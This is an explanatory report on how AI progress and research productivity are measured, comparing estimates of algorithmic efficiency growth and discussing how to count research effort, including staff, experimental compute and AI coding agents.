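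The most capable models come from companies that publish only part of their research. Every model on Epoch AI's list of record holders since September 2024 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A count of papers leaves out the work these laboratories don't publish. A benchmark index reflects the results of that work, but a count of authors leaves out many of the people who did it. If unpublished company research has grown faster than academic research, as the growth in company staff suggests, dividing the index by the number of authors will understate how fast research productivity is falling.

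## Algorithmic efficiency as the measure of output

Unlike the benchmark index, algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from the capability, training compute and release date of many models, either by comparing models of equal capability or by fitting an equation to models of differing capability.

### Holding capability fixed

In the simpler method, researchers pick a level of capability and track the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. Suppose one developer needs 900 units at the start of 2023, another needs 200 a year later, and a third needs 100 at the start of 2025. Researchers plot the logarithm of each figure against its date and fit a straight line. Here the line shows the compute needed falling ninefold in two years, so efficiency tripled each year on average.

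Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this idea in 2020 to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for programs to label. They rebuilt popular open-source models and found that matching AlexNet, the best program of 2012, by then took 44 times less compute, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months over seven or eight years, a gain of 1.7× a year.

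Hernandez and Brown trained the models themselves, so they knew the compute. Outsiders cannot do that for the leading language models, and few models have both similar capability and a credible compute estimate. With so few data points, the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on release dates. If the third developer in the example had published six months earlier, the fitted line would show efficiency rising more than fourfold a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this implies a 5^12-fold gain per year, or about 244 million-fold.

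To find enough models to compare, Ho, Denain and colleagues grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide on their original scale. In each band they kept the models that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a line if at least three remained. The yearly gains ran from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The width of the bands is a problem because, by their own estimate of how capability rises with compute, 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. A low-compute model near the bottom of a band can therefore look like a year's progress over a high-compute one near the top.

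Aaron Scher used the same method in 2025 and got a median of 16× a year, according to Epoch AI. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI also compares one pair of models with about the same training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b. The newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

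### Reading efficiency off the remainder

The other method uses models of every capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues write a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

Here F is training compute, and k is the capability a model gains each time its compute grows by a factor of e. The last term, b, covers everything else that makes the model better. If b rises by Δb in a year, getting the same gain from the old methods would have taken e^(Δb/k) times as much compute. That factor is the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

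Suppose a developer trains two models by the same recipe, one with 100 units of compute and one with 1,000, and they score 1.00 and 1.40. The tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 0.40, so k, the gain per unit increase in the natural log of compute, is 0.40/ln 10, or 0.174. A year later, a new model trained with 4,000 units scores 1.95, a gain of 0.55. The extra compute accounts for 0.174 × ln 4, or 0.24, of that gain. The remaining 0.31 must come from a better recipe, and it is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.31/0.174), or about 6.

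The answer is very sensitive to k because a lower k leaves a larger remainder and makes each unit of it worth more compute.

| Slope k | Gain explained by compute | Remainder | Efficiency gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 24× |
| 0.174 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 6× |
| 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3× |

These are realistic values of k. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the slope within three families of models from Meta, because the members of a family share their data and methods and differ mainly in compute. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. With b rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, the average slope of 0.168 implies that efficiency grew by about 6× a year. Using each family's own slope gives 5×, 4× and 20×, respectively. They distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

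The three families contain only twelve models. Estimating k from every model with known compute instead gives 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7× a year. This k is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better recipes, so the fit attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated the effects of compute and release date together, and got 20× a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. Because compute rose over time, the data cannot easily separate the two effects, and the estimated yearly gain ranges from about 3× to 20× depending on the method.

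Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the remainder method to METR's time horizon. Their formula is

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon ÷ ε) − growth of training compute

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. They estimated ε at about 0.45 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Round numbers close to theirs show how the formula works. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its continuous growth rate is 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the rate at which effective compute must have grown. Training compute grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is a rate of 1.39. That leaves 1.23 for better methods, or 3.4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues' own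 data gave 3.5×, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×.

An earlier version of the remainder method came from computer vision. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted an equation to over a hundred image-labelling models and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues adapted it to language. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's errors shrink as it grows:

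L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants to fit, unrelated to the same letters in the research equation. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D, each by a constant percentage per year. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. If better methods double the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, they double effective compute every 8 months.

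They fitted this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using loss on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of newspaper text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They then compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a similar average of 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.6× to 256× a year.

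### The published estimates

There are two newer estimates for language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They found that a given score took 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of both Ho papers, weighed the earlier studies in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed 10× a year.

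| Estimate for language models | How obtained | Efficiency gain per year | Interval (95% unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Remainder, from text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Remainder, slope from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same | Remainder, slope from all models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| The same | Remainder, compute and date fitted together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
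| The same | Fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× (range of results) |
| Scher | Fixed capability | 16× | 2× to 200× (80%, around his guess of 20×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Remainder, from time horizons | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Remainder, with developers separated | 3.5× | not stated |
| Anson Ho's judgement | Weighing the other studies | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

People usually quote the lowest of these estimates, rounded up to 3× a year, as the rate of algorithmic progress. It also has the narrowest interval of the main estimates, which is misleading. When Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data, the central figure stayed the same but the interval widened to 1.5× to 64×. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3× to 60×.

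The estimates in the table also share data and assumptions, so their agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent estimates would be. Four of the rows come from one paper, whose main estimate takes its slope from Llama models, and Whitfill and colleagues also took theirs partly from Llama models.

### Why they differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the figures for training compute. Companies rarely publish these for their best models, so researchers estimate them, and any error in the estimates carries over to the result. If the newer model in the example above had used 2,000 units instead of 4,000, its developer's methods would have improved by a factor of 12 instead of 6.

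Parker Whitfill objects that the equation used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if all laboratories had equally good methods at any moment. Suppose two laboratories never improve their methods, but one needs 400 units of compute to reach a given capability and the other needs 100. If most models from 2023 come from the first and most from 2024 come from the second, the fit will show a fourfold gain even though neither laboratory has improved, or a fourfold loss if the order is reversed. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper estimated, and calls the objection potentially devastating.

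To deal with this, Mertens and colleagues gave each major developer its own term in their equation, alongside terms for compute and release period. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently and Microsoft 60 times more efficiently. Among models from the same developer, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Such gaps are many times larger than a year's progress, so a change in which models enter the data can easily outweigh the trend.

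In the same data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a normalized score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, far more than the 7.5× that Mertens and colleagues attribute to progress shared by the whole field. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. The fixed-capability method always tracks the smallest model that reaches the target score, so it mixes shared progress with the advantages of particular companies and the peculiarities of particular models.

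Mertens and colleagues separate the developers but treat each one's advantage as fixed over the whole period. If OpenAI's private methods improved faster than the field's, the excess ends up in the unexplained part of the equation, and 3.5× understates OpenAI's progress. This matters for measuring research productivity because staff growth is best documented for the leading companies, and dividing the field's shared progress by one company's staff would combine two different populations. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside the companies among the biggest unknowns that new data could resolve.

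Another gap is post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after the main training run on text, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left it out. The later studies include some of its benefits, because it raises benchmark scores, but have little data on the compute it uses. Counting the benefit without the compute makes efficiency look too high. The effect can be large, and Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models were equivalent to about a tenfold gain in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics questions. Developers have also moved resources towards post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

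Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar error. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute. Training it required BERT, and the two together took about 3% more compute than BERT alone, so a dataset that counts only DistilBERT's own compute would wrongly show a gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Including them changed the estimate only from 6× to 5×, but some distilled models probably remain in both versions because developers don't always disclose distillation.

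Developers may also tune their models to the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that the leading companies report with scores from benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on average on the reported benchmarks, a gap equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large. At their average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in efficiency. This gap would distort the yearly growth rate only if tuning had become more common over time.

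### Data or algorithms

All these estimates attribute to "algorithms" whatever progress compute does not explain. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this label is wrong and thinks better data has contributed far more than most other improvements. He accepts that algorithms account for some of the remainder, but finds few recent algorithmic changes that had a very large effect. His main example of one is the switch to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and he notes that even this depends on having the right problems.

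Changes in how developers prepare training data support his view. They used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages, adjust the mixture and add synthetic text, which other models write for the tasks developers want a model to do well. They spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had over $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Ho also compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, theirs should differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not very different. Better data could explain much of that gap, but he isn't convinced the effect is large enough, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress.

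*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests the idea more directly. The researchers combined published model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with open datasets from the same years, which ranged from about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages linked from Reddit to far larger and more carefully filtered scrapes of the web. This let them change either the design or the data while holding the other fixed. Better data made a larger difference than better designs. But they worked at a relatively small scale and tested only pre-training, the main training run on text, and they call it naive to conclude that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering.

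Older evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues divided efficiency gains between better use of parameters and better use of data, and attributed nearly all of them to better use of data. They could not tell whether models learned more from the same text or the text had improved. Ho has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split.

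Estimates of algorithmic efficiency also depend on how capability is measured. Data written to teach programming or mathematics should help much more on tests of those subjects than on predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. If targeted data drove much of the recent progress, estimates based on benchmarks should be higher than those based on text prediction. Most benchmark estimates are 6× to 20×, compared with 2.7× for text prediction, but the one from Mertens and colleagues is only 3.5×, so the pattern isn't decisive.

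A test of research productivity should count the people who produce the gains it measures. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year and data accounts for two-thirds of that gain in logarithms. Data then contributes 3.3× a year and algorithms 1.8×. Crediting the full gain to machine learning researchers would triple their apparent productivity. This error would not affect the trend in productivity if data's share stayed constant. But if that share has grown, as spending on data suggests, the productivity of algorithm researchers has fallen faster than the combined figures show.

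One could instead count everyone who works on data, including contractors who write problems and grade answers. That would match the combined output, but much of this work is more like production than research. A better data filter is an idea that others can reuse on any text, whereas new exercises have to be written for each subject. Synthetic data is even harder to classify, because a better algorithm may have produced it.

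### The price of a fixed task

Some researchers avoid the problem of secret training compute by tracking what customers pay for a given level of performance. These prices are public for every company that sells access to its models. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that this cost falls each year by a factor close to the 6× it gives for training efficiency.

Prices, however, follow the cost of running a model, which can change independently of the cost of training it. A developer may train a small model on far more text than usual to make it cheap to run, which lowers both its price and its training efficiency. Prices also fall when chips improve or competition cuts profits, neither of which is progress in algorithms. Prices are therefore a useful check on whether efficiency is rising at all, but a poor measure of what research has achieved.

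### Has the rate held steady?

To tell whether research productivity is falling, we need to know how fast efficiency grew at different dates, which most of the studies don't show. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues built a constant yearly growth rate into their main equation, and most of the others report one average for their whole period. The constant rate is therefore largely an assumption, and dividing it by a growing number of researchers will automatically show declining productivity.

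Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant rate by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, for each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They warn that their data could not detect a modest change. Comparing studies suggests a steady rate. In their data, efficiency improved 2.7× a year from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss, the measure Cunningham and colleagues used, fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2026. Because the two rates come from different measures, a slow change could easily go unnoticed.

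Single inventions may also account for much of the trend. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the gain was equivalent to using 7 times as much compute (interval 3 to 46), or to nearly two years of average progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes long periods of small refinements between rare changes of this kind. If that is right, measured productivity depends heavily on whether the period studied includes one of these changes.

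The clearest sign of a change is the acceleration of early 2024, when yearly progress on the original scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. If compute grew fourfold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, their equation implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2× a year before the acceleration and about 15× a year after it. In continuous terms, the growth rate nearly quadrupled, from 0.7 to 2.7. The midpoints of the two periods are about a year and a half apart. If the staff of the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, it would have multiplied by three to five in that time. On these figures, the growth rate of efficiency and the number of staff rose by similar factors, so research productivity was roughly constant around 2024.

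That result is fragile. When Ho, Denain and colleagues ran their test for accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Also, every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses more compute to answer each question. The equation counts only training compute, so any gain from longer answers shows up as an improvement in methods.

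## Counting research effort

The calculation that found research productivity roughly constant around 2024 divided progress by the number of staff at the leading companies. Other measures of effort give different results, because the number of people who publish on machine learning has grown more slowly than the companies' staff, and the stock of computers researchers use for experiments has probably grown faster than either.

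### Company staff or the whole field

The estimate that company staff grew two- to threefold a year comes from imperfect counts. Epoch AI collects staff numbers from company statements and the press, and tries to count full-time, permanent employees. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took theirs from PitchBook, a commercial database on private companies. Market-research firms often report higher staff counts than the press does, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the reason is unclear because the firms don't publish their methods. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's staff grows 1.7× a year and Anthropic's 3×. The headline rates in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* are 2× for OpenAI, 2.4× for Anthropic and only 1.4× for Google DeepMind. Such gaps compound, so after three years a company has 4.9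 times its original staff at 1.7× a year and eight times at 2×.

The companies are also hard to compare. Epoch AI counts everyone at OpenAI but only the main AI division at Google, where many people in support roles belong to other divisions. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource.

A broad count covers everyone who publishes on a subject. Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers. Their results imply that the number of authors grew about 90% a year in deep-learning computer vision and about 60% a year in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The number grew 7% to 9% a year in two older subjects, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true).

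Much of this difference comes from the subject's age and how Erdil and colleagues defined it. They counted a vision paper only if OpenAlex also classified it as deep learning, which few people used in 2012, when their vision data begin. A researcher who switched to deep learning after years of work on vision is therefore counted as a new researcher.

A count of researchers in a narrow, young field grows quickly because it starts from a low base. If a field of 10,000 researchers grows 10% a year, and half of its newcomers join a speciality that begins with 500 people, the speciality doubles in the first year.

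| Year | Whole field | Growth | Speciality | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | | 500 | |
| 1 | 11,000 | 1.10× | 1,000 | 2.00× |
| 2 | 12,100 | 1.10× | 1,550 | 1.55× |
| 3 | 13,310 | 1.10× | 2,155 | 1.39× |
| 4 | 14,641 | 1.10× | 2,821 | 1.31× |

If the technology improves at a constant percentage rate, research productivity per person in the speciality halves in the first year and falls by 24% in the fourth. Per person in the whole field, it falls by 9% every year. Counting only people in the speciality makes productivity appear to fall steeply and then more slowly, although the difficulty of the research never changed.

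Which count is correct depends on who produced the progress. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone who researches game-playing. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up because they didn't know how to add up the research behind electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed. Machine learning has the same problem. OpenAI built its models on the transformer, which came from Google, so a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the people who invented it. A count of all AI authors includes them, along with thousands of people who apply existing methods to medical images or crop yields and never try to make training more efficient.

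### What one more person adds

PitchBook's headcounts combine researchers and engineers with people in operations and product roles. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't distort estimates of growth in research staff as long as the ratio between the two groups stays constant. But if a company grows from 1,000 employees, half of them researchers, to 2,500, 40% of them researchers, its total staff has grown 2.5× while its research staff has grown only 2×.

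There is some evidence of such a shift. Epoch AI found that the recent increase in job openings at the leading companies was concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Openings reflect hiring plans, not current staff, but if companies fill these roles, using total staff to measure research effort will overstate its growth and make research productivity appear to fall faster than it does.

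New researchers may also differ in productivity from those already in the field. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the last researchers a growing field recruits may not be as productive as the average one. If 100 researchers each contribute 10 units of effort and the next 100 each contribute 6, headcount doubles but effort rises only from 1,000 units to 1,600. Output per head then drops by a fifth, even if ideas are no harder to find and each researcher works as well as before. Headcount could instead understate the growth in effort at the leading companies, because they can recruit the most productive people from the rest of the field.

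### Spending and prices

Spending is an alternative to headcount as a measure of research effort, and it covers computers as well as people. But it has to be converted into quantities, and the result depends on which price is used.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a factor of 1.8. If, for illustration, the price of computation fell by 30% over the year, the company would have bought about 2.6 times as much of it. Bloom and colleagues' method would instead divide the spending by a researcher's wage. If wages rose by 10%, it would show research effort growing by a factor of only 1.6. The method was reasonable for industries that spend mostly on people, but in machine learning it treats the price of computation as rising with wages, which understates the growth in effort and makes research look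 more productive than it is.

Rising wages also make research effort hard to measure from payroll alone. Average pay can double because the same people have become scarcer, which leaves effort unchanged, or because the company has replaced its staff with better researchers, which raises effort.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls fast and wages don't. Whitfill and Wu had to assemble their own prices. For wages, they used the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where available, and job advertisements and salary websites otherwise. For compute, they used chip rental prices, adjusted for speed, and guessed which chips each company used each year.

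### Weighting people and computers together

To combine the inputs into one quantity, we need to know how much each contributes. Let I be research effort, as in the research equation. Over a short period its growth rate is

g_I = ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the growth rates of the inputs. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises when that input alone rises by 1%.

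Nobody can observe the elasticities directly, but spending reveals them under certain conditions. A laboratory that wants a given amount of effort as cheaply as possible will buy each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of effort, m. Otherwise it could move a dollar from one input to another and get more for the same money. One extra unit of input i, which costs p_i, therefore adds m × p_i to effort. If the laboratory uses X_i units, a 1% increase in the input adds 1% of m × p_i × X_i. Expressed as a fraction of total effort, this gives

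ε_i = m p_i X_i / I

The elasticities are thus proportional to spending. If doubling every input doubles effort, they also add up to 1, so m times total spending equals I. Each elasticity is then simply the input's share of spending, S_i, and

g_I = S₁g₁ + S₂g₂ + …

Assuming that doubling the inputs doubles effort loses no generality, because effort has no natural unit and λ in the research equation accounts for any diminishing returns to total effort. Equivalently, effort growth is the growth of total spending minus the average growth of input prices, calculated with the same weights.

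Cost minimization is a stronger assumption. A company that cannot get all the chips it wants at the market price would gain more from another chip than the chip costs, so compute deserves a larger weight than its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares remain informative when companies choose imperfectly, since they reflect what the companies believe each input is worth. The weights also have to be updated as the shares change. Over a short period, this makes it unnecessary to know how far compute can replace researchers, but a projection several years ahead requires knowing it.

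### The weights and a worked example

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. Figures from company accounts are similar. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and its competitor Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff therefore made up 25% and 28% of their combined spending on staff and research compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and other expenses, so its staff share was at most 41%. All three companies' staff costs include people who do no research.

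Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI subtracted its own estimates of what those runs cost from OpenAI's reported total spending, so the remaining 90% includes synthetic data and basic research as well as trial runs.

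Whitfill and Wu assumed a very different split. Following a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and every year. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the spending reported as training went on runs that never became products. The size of the ratio matters little for growth rates, but keeping it constant makes research compute grow as fast as training compute. Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

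Cunningham and colleagues use the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips, which grows about 3.3× a year, as a proxy for experimental compute. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the developers of the leading models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending, including the cost of serving customers, grows 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic.

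Now take a third for staff, growing 2.5× a year, and two-thirds for experimental compute, growing 3.3×. In continuous rates,

g_I = ⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 = 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.10

which means that research effort triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also settle on tripling, on the grounds that staff and experimental compute each grow by about that much. The exact shares hardly affect the result. With staff at 25% of spending, effort grows 3.1× a year, and at 41% it grows 2.9×, because the two inputs grow at similar rates. The growth of compute has a larger effect. If experimental compute grew 4.5× a year, in line with the training compute of notable models, effort would grow 3.7× a year.

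The acceleration of early 2024 shows how much estimates of research productivity depend on the measure of effort. In the previous estimate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.9 between two periods a year and a half apart. The table divides that factor by the growth of each measure of effort over the same time.

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Growth over 18 months | Change in research productivity |
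|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in reinforcement learning | 1.6× | 2.0× | +95% |
| Authors in deep-learning vision | 1.9× | 2.6× | +50% |
| Company staff, low estimate | 2× | 2.8× | +38% |
| Company staff, high estimate | 3× | 5.2× | −25% |
| Staff and experimental compute, weighted | 3× | 5.2× | −25% |

The author counts mostly describe earlier years, so the top two rows are only illustrative. Still, with the same measure of progress, research productivity can appear to have nearly doubled or to have fallen by a quarter, depending only on who and what is counted as research effort. A better estimate of progress would not settle this disagreement.

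### AI systems as research labour

The weighted calculation leaves out research labour by AI systems, which hardly existed until recently. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems contributed none before 2025, and regarded this as very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Assuming no contribution is no longer tenable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) at the company were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization, up from below 1 before June.

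The simplest way to include these workdays is to add them to the human ones. Total workdays per person would then have risen from fewer than 2 to 4.1 in about three months, more than doubling research effort with no change in staff. This almost certainly overstates the increase, because over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, makes a related objection to growth models in which doubling the number of virtual researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), he argues that there are limits to how far people or machines can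 divide, coordinate and recombine research.

The formula weights agents by what the laboratory spends on running them, which is the cost of inference, the computation a trained model uses when it works. In July 2026, in its launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI stated that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to imply much faster growth in research effort than their own figure, a tripling. However, a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI gave neither the starting nor the final value.

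A 100-fold rise in the agents' share of compute can also leave research effort unchanged. If total compute stays the same, every chip-hour the agents gain is taken from experiments. For a laboratory that minimizes its costs, the last chip-hour is worth the same in either use, so moving it adds no growth in the formula. Effort rises only if the laboratory buys more compute or if an hour of inference now yields more useful work. The second is the likely reason for moving so much compute to agents.

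To account for improvements in AI agents, Cunningham and colleagues define the effective number of AI researchers as K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute they use and C is the model's capability. If C is the exponential of the ECI, estimates of γ run from 0.15 to 0.3. With the ECI rising 14 points a year, each unit of inference would then provide 8 to 67 times as many effective researchers after a year. If inference is 5% of research spending, this would add 0.1 to 0.2 to the growth rate of effort, which was 1.10 without it. At 20% of spending, it would add 0.4 to 0.8. These figures give only a rough idea of the size of the effect, because the γ estimates come from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

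Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share for any laboratory, but OpenAI's figures allow a crude guess. The median member of its research organization used over $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges outside customers, and the 90th percentile used over $7,000, which together imply an average of at least $940. At $940 a day, 5,000 people would use about $1.2 billion of inference over 250 working days. That is a small fraction of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026, although that sum also pays for serving customers.

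It may not stay small. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's spending rising from near zero in February to about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. Four more doublings would turn $1.2 billion into about $19 billion.

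Another approach is to ask people how much faster AI makes them work. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. Staff at Anthropic reported about 4×, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. An influential trial of early-2025 tools had found that AI slowed engineers down. Even an accurate figure would apply only to labour. If labour still has a third of the weight in the formula, quadrupling what staff get done multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and a gain of 1.4× raises it by only 12%. A formula that uses these figures has to leave out inference, or it will count the agents twice.

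Other indicators are easier to collect but harder to convert into a measure of research effort. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but writing more code is not the same as doing more research. In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index in which its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the total amount, so it would also rise if people did less.

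Counting AI as research effort can change whether productivity appears to be rising or falling. Suppose a laboratory keeps 1,000 researchers for two years while its experimental compute triples and its AI agents use ten times as much inference. Over the period, staff account for 30% of spending, experiments for 60% and inference for 10%. Efficiency increases 3-fold in the first year and 5.2-fold in the second, so its continuous growth rate is 50% higher in the second year.

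| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of efficiency | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Experimental compute | 1 | 3 |
| Inference for agents | 1 | 10 |
| Research effort, weighted | 1 | 2.4 |
| Growth per researcher (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Growth per unit of effort (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 62 |

Output per researcher rises by 50%, but output per unit of effort falls by 38%. If the agents also became eight times as effective per unit of inference, effort would triple instead, and output per unit of effort would fall by half. A company deciding whether to hire more researchers would look at output per researcher. Testing whether ideas are getting harder to find requires output per unit of effort, and computing that for a real laboratory requires spending shares that no laboratory publishes.

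## Fitting the research equation to data

Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives r only if both have grown steadily. Erdil and colleagues compared this shortcut with three more careful ways of estimating the research equation, and tried them on the American economy, a chess program and four other kinds of software. The equation has three unknown constants (θ, β and λ), and estimating them all takes data on both growth and effort from at least three periods, plus a fourth to allow for random noise.

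### Dividing growth rates

The shortcut, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method, needs only the average growth rates of the technology and of effort. It estimates r, but not β or λ, and gives no margin of error.

The exact solution of the research equation shows when it misleads:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × (I^λ added up from time 0 to t)

The technology, raised to the power β, grows in proportion to accumulated effort. Suppose that β and λ are both 0.5, so the true r is 1, and that effort grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The technology starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year, because the field is new and has many easy discoveries left. After ten years it has reached 18, an average growth rate of 29% a year. The naive method divides 29 by 10 and gives an r of 2.9. The effect of the early burst becomes small only after several decades. Growth rates from the fifth decade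 alone give an r of 1.09.

The naive method therefore works best in old fields where growth has become steady. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works when effort rises continuously and λ is large, because recent effort then far exceeds all earlier effort. It is least reliable when λ is small.

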